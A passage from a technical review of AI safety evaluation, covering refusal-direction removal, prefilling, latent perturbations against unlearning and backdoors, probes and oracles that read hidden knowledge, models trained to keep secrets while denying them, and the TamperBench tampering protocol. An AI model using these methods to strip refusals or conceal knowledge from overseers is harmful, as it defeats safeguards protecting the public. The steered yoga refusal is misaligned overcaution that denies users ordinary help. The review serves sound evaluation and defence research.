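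The attack did worse with more freedom, scoring only 20% when 20 soft tokens were fitted for each question. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the perturbation becomes very good at producing the opening of the answer but the rest gets worse.

The comparison with the original model also makes the attack look more effective than it was, because the attacked model had 20 chances at each question and the original had one. Sampling 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model, without any attack, recovered 27.8%. Much of the knowledge must therefore have been easy to elicit.

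Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran a similar attack but made the answer the target. They trained two models on facts about invented authors, applied seven unlearning methods, and counted how many soft tokens it took to make the model output each answer. For Llama-2-7B, the average was 2.95 before unlearning, between 3.06 and 3.40 afterwards, and 3.07 for the original model, which had not been trained on those facts. None of the differences was statistically significant. Because the original model needed about as many soft tokens, the similar counts before and after unlearning are not evidence that unlearning failed. A single soft token could also make a model print 150 random characters, which no training set is likely to have contained.

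Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, had already measured how much text a perturbation can dictate. Fort chose random sequences of tokens as targets and optimized perturbations to the embeddings until the model produced the sequences exactly. The longest sequence that an attack could force about half the time followed a simple rule:

t_max = κ · f · a / n

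Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, f is the share of each activation vector that the attacker may change, and n is the number of prompts that must each yield their own target under the same perturbation. The constant κ depends on the model. For Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, Fort's two estimates were about 119 and 128, so an attacker who controlled one token's activations could dictate more than a hundred tokens of output.

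One activation vector can control many output tokens because it holds far more bits than a token does. Each vector in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 entries of 16 bits, or 32,768 bits in all, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes log₂ 50,304 ≈ 15.6 bits. If every bit of activation controlled one bit of output, one vector could control about 2,100 tokens. The measured number was 128, so the attacker needs about 16 bits of activation for each bit of output, and between 15 and 25 in the other Pythia models. In the smallest Pythia model, an attacker needed about eight input tokens to control one output token, but could control 24 with a single freely chosen activation vector.

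The answer to a factual question is often only a few tokens long, and a perturbation fitted to one question can control many times that number. If the perturbation was fitted to produce the answer, its success is no evidence that the model knew it. Fitting one perturbation to several prompts reduces the number of tokens it can control for each. With κ = 128 and eight prompts, it can control 16 tokens per prompt. Fort did not test more than eight prompts, but if the same rule held for a hundred, the perturbation could still control about one token per prompt, which is enough for some short answers.

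A universal perturbation is therefore convincing only when tested on questions that were not used to find it. Schwinn and colleagues also optimized a perturbation on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions, and the unlearned model then answered 28.6% of the others correctly. Because the search had not used those questions, the answers must have come from the model. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests a second control, which is to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. Limiting the perturbation's size should also help, but Fort's rule does not include its length and so does not show how small ε must be.

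### Removing or adding a single direction

Some latent-space attacks need no search for a target text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on a set of harmful and a set of harmless instructions, and averaged the activations for each set. The difference between the two averages is a vector that points from "harmless" to "harmful". Dividing it by its length gives a unit vector r.

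Suppose that activations have only two entries, and that the average is (5, 6) for harmful prompts and (2, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r = (0.6, 0.8). To remove this direction from an activation h, the attacker subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

For h = (3, 1), the dot product is h·r = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The part of h along r is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), and subtracting it from h gives h′ = (1.44, −1.08). Nothing is left along r, since h′·r = 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0.

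Steering is a simpler operation that adds a multiple of the vector to each activation, h′ = h + αr. It shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas removal shifts each one by the amount of the vector it contains. Xiang and colleagues used steering to recover facts about fictional authors that a model had been made to forget. Evaluators also try steering and random noise on models that may recognize a test or hide what they can do.

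Arditi and colleagues removed the direction r at every layer and token in 13 open models with up to 72 billion weights. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions before the removal, and complied with many of them afterward. Adding r made models refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Since the researchers computed r without using any answers, r cannot have supplied the content of the harmful responses. Removing r is therefore much better evidence that a model already had the knowledge than a perturbation fitted to an answer.

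General ability barely changed. When Arditi and colleagues made the removal permanent by editing the weights, which has exactly the same effect, the largest model in each family stayed within 1.4 points of its original MMLU score. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions are about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

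For some models, the results depended heavily on the default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). Llama-2-70B gave harmful answers to 4.4% of requests with the prompt and 62.9% without it. Qwen-72B's rates were 78.0% and 79.2%. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the system prompt out, so a test that keeps it may badly understate the risk.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions that share a large component. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all the kinds suppressed refusal broadly. Arditi and colleagues leave open what their direction represents. It could be harm or danger rather than refusal.

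Removal can also fail by damaging the model. In the two-entry example, the average activation has a component along r of 2.8 for harmless prompts and 7.8 for harmful ones. Removal sets this component to zero, which is typical of neither. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that the resulting activation may not be meaningful within the model, and reports that one model produced nonsense. An evaluator can't learn anything about the safeguard from such output. Setting the component to its usual value for harmless prompts, here 2.8, would be a gentler change.

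Two checks help show that an effect is specific to the chosen direction. One is to remove random directions instead. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), this changed one model's lean toward refusal by at most 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, wherever the researchers intervened. The other is to test whether adding the direction causes refusals and removing it stops them, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does before using a refusal direction to study multiple-choice questions.

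### Training against latent perturbations

If a perturbation can trigger harmful behaviour without anyone finding the prompt for it, developers can train the model to behave well under the perturbation. In latent adversarial training, an adversary first searches for a δ that makes the model fail, and the developer then updates the weights W so that the model gives the right response anyway. Casper, Schulze and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over the weights of a maximum over the perturbations:

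minimize over W: Σ max L(f(xᵢ; W, hᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), where each maximum is over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The researchers wanted models to withstand unfamiliar inputs, including set triggers that activate hidden behaviours called backdoors. They were not trying to stop attackers who can reach the activations. In an image classifier, latent training produced a 68% larger gain in robustness to new attacks, weighed against accuracy on ordinary images, than adversarial training on inputs. In a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%. In Llama-2-7B, latent training removed backdoors better on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings made a backdoor more persistent.

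Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a specific goal. Instead of pushing the model away from the right response in any direction, the perturbation had to produce a particular harmful response, and the developer trained the model to refuse despite it. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with attack success as judged by an automated grader:

| | Attacker supplies the start of the answer | GCG | MMLU |
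|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Further refusal training | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with perturbations | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

Most of the improvement came from further refusal training. The perturbations then cut the remaining successful attacks by half or more, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The last row combines perturbations to the embeddings with perturbations to deeper layers, so it does not show how much the deeper ones contributed. With Llama-2-7B, the same combination roughly matched or beat a leading defence on nearly every measure, using over 700 times less computation.

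The gains were clearest for backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models in which other researchers had planted a trigger for harmful answers. They used a reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores, to score responses to prompts containing the trigger. One model's score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with ordinary preference training, and to 2.7 when the training included latent perturbations, although the researchers never used the trigger in training. Adding latent perturbations gave higher scores than ordinary training in all five models.

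The method also made unlearning somewhat more durable. In a relearning attack that trained repeatedly on two examples, models recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 59.9% after unlearning with latent perturbations. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, an undefended Llama-3 model refused 10% of harmful requests after tampering, and one with latent adversarial training refused about as few. A model with the TAR defence refused 38%. Training against small latent perturbations therefore seems to protect mainly against prompts, as Casper, Schulze and colleagues intended, and much less against people who can change the weights.

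### Tampering without training: the 2026 tests

Developers of open-weight models have mostly designed their defences to resist fine-tuning. In 2026 several researchers tested whether attackers need to fine-tune. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a workshop version of the paper by Kuo and colleagues, reports that two simple attacks raised success rates against defended models from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. One attack, called abliteration, removes the refusal direction. In the other, called prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

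Almost all of the increase came from removing the direction. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the two defences, on two standard sets of requests:

| | No attack | Prefilling | Direction removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, AdvBench | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
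| TAR, HarmBench | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

Prefilling added at most nine points, and in three of the four rows, combining it with direction removal made the attack weaker than direction removal alone. On BeaverTails, a third set of requests, prefilling raised the rate from 2% to 6% for SEAM and from 5% to 9% for TAR. Kuo and colleagues removed the direction with a low-rank edit to the weights, so by a strict definition their attack was a weight-space attack.

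TAR's rate on HarmBench was 29% before any attack, which is above the "under 10%" in the headline range. The full paper gives the upper end of that range as 96% in one place and 97% in another. It also reports 33% for direction removal against TAR on HarmBench in one table and 77% in another, for what appears to be the same search. As before, the success rates for direction removal count the best result from up to 96 versions of the edit for each request.

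Damage to the model may explain part of TAR's resistance. Before any attack, the defended model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model.

Prefilling may matter more than the table suggests. Kuo and colleagues used one fixed opening, while *Sockpuppetting* reports a 90% success rate against an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B when the attacker can try three openings. Prefilling and removing the direction can also reinforce each other in smaller models. With a three-billion-weight Llama defended by SEAM, success on BeaverTails rose from 3% to 20% with prefilling alone, to 41% with the direction removed alone, and to 80% with both. The combined gain of 77 points exceeds the 55-point sum of the separate gains.

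*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion with three other models, including Qwen3.5-9B and a small model whose developers built safety into its pretraining. Harmful responses rose substantially when the researchers removed the refusal direction or combined prefilling with a malicious system prompt. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares four recent model families with their predecessors and concludes that removing the refusal direction has not become uniformly harder.

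Kuo and colleagues also tried to train models to resist direction removal. Their method removes the direction during training and updates the weights to make harmful answers less likely even with the direction removed. In Gemma-3-1B, it cut the success of direction removal from 93% to 49%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. Adding the method to TAR in Llama-3.1-8B cut the success of fine-tuning attacks from 50.4% to 43.0% and that of direction removal from 83% to 67%.

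## Attacks that read what a model's representations hold

An extraction attack doesn't change the model's weights or activations, so it can't insert an answer into the model as a fitted perturbation can. But the answer may still come from the reader, the tool that turns activations into words or labels. Readers range from a single matrix multiplication to a whole language model. The more information a reader already contains or can learn, the harder it is to show that an answer came from the activations.

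### The logit lens

The simplest reader is a part of the model itself. At the end of an ordinary run, the model multiplies the last activation by its output embedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score (a logit), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with the activation h at an earlier layer ℓ:

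D_ℓ = softmax(U h_ℓ)

Suppose activations have only two entries and the vocabulary has three words, with rows (1, 0) for "Spain", (0, 1) for "France" and (−1, 0) for "the". An activation of (2, 1) then gives scores of 2, 1 and −2, which softmax turns into 72%, 27% and 1%. "Spain" is the most probable word at this layer, even if the model finally produces a different one.

In most language models, each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it, so a likely answer often shows up in the lens several layers before the end. The lens needs no training, so it can't have picked up answers from an evaluator's examples. But it can miss information that a layer stores in a form that doesn't match the output matrix.

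### Facts that model editing was meant to delete

Model editing changes a few weights to alter one fact. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether facts "deleted" this way remained in the model. They chose 587 facts that GPT-J, an older open model, could state correctly in one token. For each fact, they edited the model to answer "dummy" instead, using ROME, which rewrites one weight matrix in one layer.

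Their first attack collects the k most probable tokens at each of several layers. The second looks for the tokens whose probability changes most from one layer to the next, in other words the largest and smallest entries of

D_ℓ₊₁ − D_ℓ

If "Spain" has probabilities of 1%, 40% and 0% at three successive layers while "the" stays at 30%, the second attack selects "Spain" but not "the". The probability of "Spain" should rise and then fall like this if the model still retrieves the fact and then suppresses it.

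Both attacks produce a set of candidates C, and Patil and colleagues count a success whenever the right answer is somewhere in it:

Success@B = share of facts whose answer lies in C, where C holds at most B tokens

The top 5 tokens at 4 layers give at most 20 candidates, and fewer if a token appears at more than one layer. The top 500 would give up to 2,000, about 4% of GPT-J's vocabulary, and an attack that listed the whole vocabulary would never fail. A limit of 20 makes sense for private data, because someone who has 20 possible passwords can try them all. But finding the right answer among 20 candidates is less convincing as evidence that the model still holds a fact. For example, a list of 20 common languages, written without looking inside the model, will usually include a person's native language.

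With 20 candidates, the better attack found 38% of the deleted answers, and with a single candidate it found 18%. An attack that only rephrased the question and sampled answers found 29% with 20 candidates. Patil and colleagues then varied what the edit trained the model to do. The table shows how often each attack succeeded with 20 candidates:

| Aim of the edit | Top tokens at each layer | Rise and fall | Rephrased question |
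|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Make the true answer improbable | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Give a particular false answer | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% |
| Keep the true answer out of the top tokens at chosen layers | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Make all tokens about equally probable at chosen layers | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |

The last defence cut the success rate of both lens attacks to under 3%, but rephrased questions recovered 28% of the answers. The model still held these facts after the edit, although the lens attacks could no longer read them. The defence in the row above worked against the attack it targeted but much less well against the other one.

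When the edit planted a false answer, the true one almost always stayed among the candidates, perhaps because the edit only raised the false answer above it. But on a second set of questions, called zsRE, the top-token attack found the true answer only 21% of the time after such an edit.

MEMIT, a method that spreads each edit over several layers, usually left more of the deleted information in the model than ROME did. With "dummy" as the target answer, the top-token attack recovered 89% of the deleted zsRE answers. Patil and colleagues note that MEMIT's edits may have been weaker, since they also changed the model's final answers less completely.

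### Linear probes on unlearned models

A linear probe computes one probability from an activation h:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The evaluator picks a yes-or-no property, such as whether a proposed answer is correct, and collects activations for examples where the truth is known. Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for "yes" examples and close to 0 for "no" examples. With w = (1, −2), b = 0 and h = (3, 1), w·h + b is 1 and p is 0.73.

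To test unlearning, the evaluator trains the probe on some questions about the subject the model was meant to forget and tests it on others. If the probe picks the right answers to the test questions, the activations probably still separate true answers from false ones.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, probed the Llama-2-7B model trained to forget Harry Potter, which Schwinn and colleagues also attacked. By the developers' own measure, the unlearned model's familiarity with the books had fallen by 77%. Lynch and colleagues wrote 1,239 trivia questions with GPT-4's help, each with one right and one wrong option, and trained a probe at every layer. The probes did about as well on the unlearned model as on the original for easy questions, and slightly worse for hard ones.

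The easy questions provide weaker evidence because their wrong options had less to do with Harry Potter than those of the hard questions, so a probe could have scored well by recognizing which option belonged to the books. The small gap on the hard questions is more convincing because they required more detailed knowledge. The probes were also hardly necessary, because the unlearned model answered short trivia questions slightly better than the original when Lynch and colleagues asked it directly. The developers had trained it to avoid the books' vocabulary, and their familiarity measure mostly tested for that vocabulary.

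*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports the opposite result for RMU (called CUT in the paper), the unlearning method that scrambles activations. On WMDP-Bio, RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% and that of Yi-34B from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers then trained probes to choose among the four options, using half the questions for training and half for testing. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. The paper concludes that RMU does more than superficially hide the information.

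This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, so any facts stored in the other layers must still be there. It also changes the activations that those other layers receive, and a probe reads these activations. A failed probe shows only that a linear probe trained on those questions could not find the answers. A different kind of attack may still succeed. For example, Hu and colleagues later restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers by training it on related text.

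### Testing the probe itself

A probe may succeed because it learned the task from its training examples, rather than because the model's representations hold the information. The activations of Llama-2-7B have 4,096 entries, so a probe on them has 4,096 weights and a constant. With fewer examples than that, such a probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Lynch and colleagues had 1,239 questions, so accuracy on the training questions could not have distinguished between the two explanations.

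Testing on new questions removes this problem but not a subtler one. The activations also encode the wording of the question, and the probe may find a pattern in the wording that happens to predict the answer. Control labels test for this. The evaluator invents an arbitrary rule that carries over from the training questions to the test questions, for example by assigning each character's name to "yes" or "no" at random and labelling every question by the name it mentions. The model can't have learned this rule, so a probe that predicts it must have learned it from the examples. The useful figure is the difference:

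selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

A probe that scores 85% on real labels and 80% on control labels provides very little evidence about the model. The evidence is much stronger if the control score is 52%. Assigning each question a random label would not work as a control, because no probe could predict the labels of new questions, so every probe's control score would be near chance. Lynch and colleagues do not mention control labels when they describe their probes, though their comparison with the original model partly addresses the same concern.

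Evaluators can also limit what the probe can learn by keeping it linear, penalizing large weights, or training it on fewer examples. If a very simple probe succeeds, it is unlikely to have learned the answers itself instead of reading them from the model. But a simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. Another check is to train the same probe on a model that never had the knowledge. If the probe does as well on that model, its accuracy comes from the questions.

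### Models trained to keep a secret

After unlearning, nobody knows for certain what a model still holds. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models to use a known secret while denying that they know it. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows instructions written in a simple code (Base64) but refuses to decode them for the user. A third answers as if it knew the user's gender but denies knowing it when asked.

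A smaller language model then acted as auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for and one exchange with the secret-keeping model, and had to guess the secret. In some trials it also received readings from the secret-keeping model's activations. For the logit lens, these were the most probable tokens at one middle layer.

The main alternative was a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

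h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with almost all of the a's equal to zero

Researchers label each direction d by looking at the text in which its coefficient a is largest. One direction might respond to recipes and another to words about women. Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor the labels of directions that were active in the exchange but rare in general text.

The table shows the auditor's results when users asked ordinary questions. The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses. The figure for the instruction is a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

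| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| With logit lens tokens | 84.0 | 18.5 | 68.2 |
| With autoencoder labels | 62.4 | 19.9 | 85.4 |
| With logit lens tokens from the untuned model | 19.4 | 13.3 | 51.5 |
| With autoencoder labels from the untuned model | 19.0 | 6.0 | 50.0 |

The logit lens worked better for a single word, as one might expect from a method that outputs words. Autoencoder labels worked better for gender, perhaps because gender shows up across many words and a label can name the general idea. Both methods lowered the score for the coded instruction, but comparing the activations directly with the embeddings of individual tokens raised it to 48.8.

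The last two rows are the control, for which the researchers took the same readings from the original model, before it had learned any secret. These readings did not help. For the secret word, they cut the success rate by more than half because irrelevant readings misled the auditor. The gains in the upper rows must therefore come from what the secret-keeping models had learned. The one exception was the coded instruction, where some readings from the original model helped slightly because it could already partly decode Base64.

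When the prompts asked for the secret directly, readings still helped with two of the three secrets. Autoencoder labels raised the score for gender from 50.5 to 87.0, and comparing activations with token embeddings raised the score for the coded instruction from 13.4 to 52.2. Readings barely helped with the secret word, where the logit lens raised success from 1.1% to 4.1%. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a request without representing the secret internally, so the activations often contain nothing to find. Prefilling scored about 96 for the instruction and 95 for gender, higher than any reading of the activations, but only 4.3% for the secret word.

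Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also leave unusually strong traces in a model's activations. In an earlier draft of the paper, the word and gender models were trained only on data about their secrets, which made the activation methods unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Evaluators need a similar precaution when they test a method for reading representations on a specially trained model, or a deception probe on a model that may be sandbagging.

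### Readers that answer in words

A newer kind of reader is itself a language model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer questions about activations. They insert an activation v from the model under study into the copy's own activations h at a placeholder in the prompt, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The prompt then includes a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The copy trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about hidden instructions, sorted text into categories, or predicted the words just before or after an activation.

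On the prompts that directly demanded the secret word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation method. On the coded instruction, it scored 59, compared with 52. That is still far below prefilling.

Such a reader might merely reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then reason about the prompt. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people and took activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. In open models, the oracles correctly answered about 14% of questions about these people, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. In Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. So the oracles read something beyond the prompt, but not reliably. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little evidence.

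An oracle can also guess from the question. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, receive no question at all. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe, one model turns an activation h into a short text z, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The first model's reward is higher the closer the rebuilt activation ĥ comes to the original:

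reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The texts were useful for suggesting hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

The individual statements are much less trustworthy. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the texts from four published autoencoders against the passages that produced the activations. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the passage or contradicted it. For a passage giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one text gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names. Yet a judge given only the texts classified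 the passages by topic, tense and similar properties with 79% to 86% accuracy.

The two findings are consistent if the texts usually get the theme right and the details wrong, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found. These researchers trust a claim more if it recurs in the readings for several neighbouring tokens. An unsupported claim could describe something the model inferred, so the error rate does not directly measure errors about the model's internal state, although invented names are hard to explain this way.

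More training does not seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about level during training, and Lek and colleagues found in reruns that it rose as the rebuilt activations improved. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that the cause is the reward, which depends only on whether a text contains enough information to regenerate the activation. A false detail can stay in the text if it helps regenerate the activation or does not interfere.

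Evaluators also need to know how often a reader mentions something that is absent. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this for fine-tuned models that each had a different target word. Wrong words rarely appeared in the readings, except for generic words. In one model family, "book" appeared in 40% of the readings for models with other target words, so its appearance was poor evidence that a model's target word was "book".

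In tests of unlearning, a language model used as the reader might also answer correctly from its own training rather than from the activation. The reader usually starts as a copy of the model under study, and a copy made before the unlearning still contains the facts that were meant to be removed. A hint of the subject in the activation might then be enough to prompt the answer. A reader built from a model that never learned the facts would remove this doubt. Otherwise, the evaluator can look for the same facts with a simpler method or a fine-tuning test.

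### Does the model use what the reader finds?

Information can be present in an activation without affecting what the model does. This matters when an evaluator wants to claim that a model is planning something or acting on a belief, because a probe may respond to a feature that is only correlated with the one the model uses. Control labels do not rule this out. The distinction does not matter for leaks of private data, since an address that someone can read from the activations has leaked whether or not the model uses it.

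An evaluator can test this directly by changing the decoded feature and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. With a linear probe, the evaluator can add a multiple of w to the activation or remove the part along w, as in the experiments on refusal directions. With a natural language autoencoder, the evaluator can edit the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a carrot, ending in "grab it". The autoencoder's description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese throughout the description, rebuilt an activation from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activation at that point. When the change was large enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house".

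The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the altered poems were incoherent. The vector may also have simply made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions implied a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the reading and added the resulting vector at a single token. The model then chose odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector, although the edit did not specify a number to choose.

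A failed intervention is harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced the activation in the rabbit poem instead of adding a difference to it, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The plan may have been spread over several tokens or mattered more at another layer, or the rebuilt activation may have been too inaccurate. In Claude Haiku 3.5, for which earlier work had found the layer where the model plans its rhymes, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse".

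## How a tampering test is set up, and how the set-up changes the verdict

An evaluator first has to decide whose behavior a tampering test should simulate. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to write better French may weaken its refusals by accident, whereas a criminal will try many attacks and keep whichever works. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) treat the first case as a problem of average-case safety and the second as a separate problem of worst-case security. They compare security claims to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover other tools or a longer attack. A claim that a model resists tampering is likewise hard to interpret unless it specifies the attacker's tools and effort.

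### The protocol, step by step

TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, illustrates these decisions. Its threat model is an attacker who holds the weights, can change them in any way, and wants a model that answers harmful requests without losing its general ability. The safeguard under test is refusal. The main experiment covers 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences against tampering or jailbreaks.

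The suite contains nine attacks. Two simulate accidents by fine-tuning on harmless text, one updating all the weights and the other using LoRA. Six fine-tune on harmful examples: one updates all the weights, one uses LoRA, one uses examples translated into French, and three use different kinds of jailbreak-tuning. The ninth searches for perturbations to the input embeddings while the model runs.

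Every fine-tuning attack uses 1,350 examples and at most 1,024 steps. A badly chosen attack can make any safeguard look strong, so Hossain and colleagues search automatically for the most damaging settings, such as the number and size of the steps. The search runs 40 trials for each model and attack, using earlier results to choose the next settings. Each trial is a complete attack followed by the safety and ability tests. For 21 models and eight fine-tuning attacks, that comes to 6,720 trials. The embedding attack takes seven to eight times as much compute per run, so they use a single configuration from earlier work. The lack of a search may partly explain why this attack has a comparatively mild effect on models with seven or eight billion weights.

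In a smaller experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack was stronger with more examples. With 64 harmful examples, the best of 70 LoRA trials had a harm score of about 0.63. With 3,000 examples, the best scored about 0.70. Letting the search try other training algorithms did not make the attack stronger.

The harm score comes from StrongREJECT, whose grader combines three judgements about each response:

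score = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it does not, while s and c rate how specific and convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a response that complies but says nothing useful. After the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10% of requests, with average ratings of 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. These figures give 0.9 × 7.57 / 8 = 0.85, which matches the model's reported average score.

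Scores depend partly on the judge, the model that grades the answers. Hossain and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for their main results and repeated the grading with a small model trained to imitate such scores. The same attacked Llama model averaged 0.85 with the first judge and 0.76 with the second. The main patterns held under both judges, but scores from different papers may not be comparable. The choice of benchmark also matters, since changes in StrongREJECT scores had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with changes on three other safety benchmarks.

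### Keeping the attacked model useful

TamperBench discards any trial in which the model loses more than 10% of its original accuracy on MMLU-Pro. From the remaining trials, it reports the one with the highest harm score. If H(i) is the harm score after trial i, U(i) the accuracy after it, and U₀ the accuracy before any attack, the rule is:

maximize H(i) over the trials with U(i) ≥ 0.9 · U₀

Suppose a search consists of only two trials:

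| | Harm score | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.10 | 50% |
| Trial A | 0.90 | 30% |
| Trial B | 0.80 | 46% |

The limit is 0.9 × 50% = 45%, so the test rejects trial A and reports 0.80. Without the limit, it would report the 0.90 from trial A, where the model lost two-fifths of its accuracy.

Qwen3-8B is a real example of this. Its accuracy fell from 59% to 18% when Hossain and colleagues removed the limit. With the limit in place, it could not have fallen below 53.1%.

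The limit also depends on a noisy measurement. TamperBench uses 560 MMLU-Pro questions, so the standard error is about two percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. A version of Qwen3-8B with a true accuracy of 52% should fail the limit, but would pass by chance about three times in ten.

A general test may also miss the ability that matters for a particular harm. When MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by that much too in 79% to 89% of cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro accuracy did not correlate with changes on LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills in biology. An evaluator worried about biological weapons would need a utility test closer to that subject.

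TamperBench searches for the settings that maximize harm and applies the utility limit only afterwards. The search may therefore use trials on settings that the limit then excludes. Applying the limit from the start of the search might lead to a more harmful model that still meets it.

### Why the highest score is too high

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores introduces an upward bias. Suppose that all 40 trials produce models with a true harm score of 0.80, and that each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of 40 such errors is, on average, about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score would average about 0.84. Taking the highest score across nine attacks adds to the bias.

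The remedy is to score the winning model again on prompts that played no part in selecting it. Repeating the training with the winning settings instead measures how reliably those settings work. If a lucky training run produces an unusually harmful model, the threat is real because an attacker can keep that model, whereas a lucky measurement only makes the model appear more harmful than it is.

An error of 0.04 would hardly change the verdict on a model that scores 0.85, but it could account for a 0.04 difference between a defended and an undefended model. The search can also err in the other direction and understate the damage, because 40 trials may miss the most damaging settings.

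### What the attacks did to 21 models

Every model had at least one attack that raised its harm score above 0.74 within the utility limit. Among the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The table shows the average over all 21 models for the six attacks that train on harmful examples:

| Attack | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
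| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style | 0.76 |

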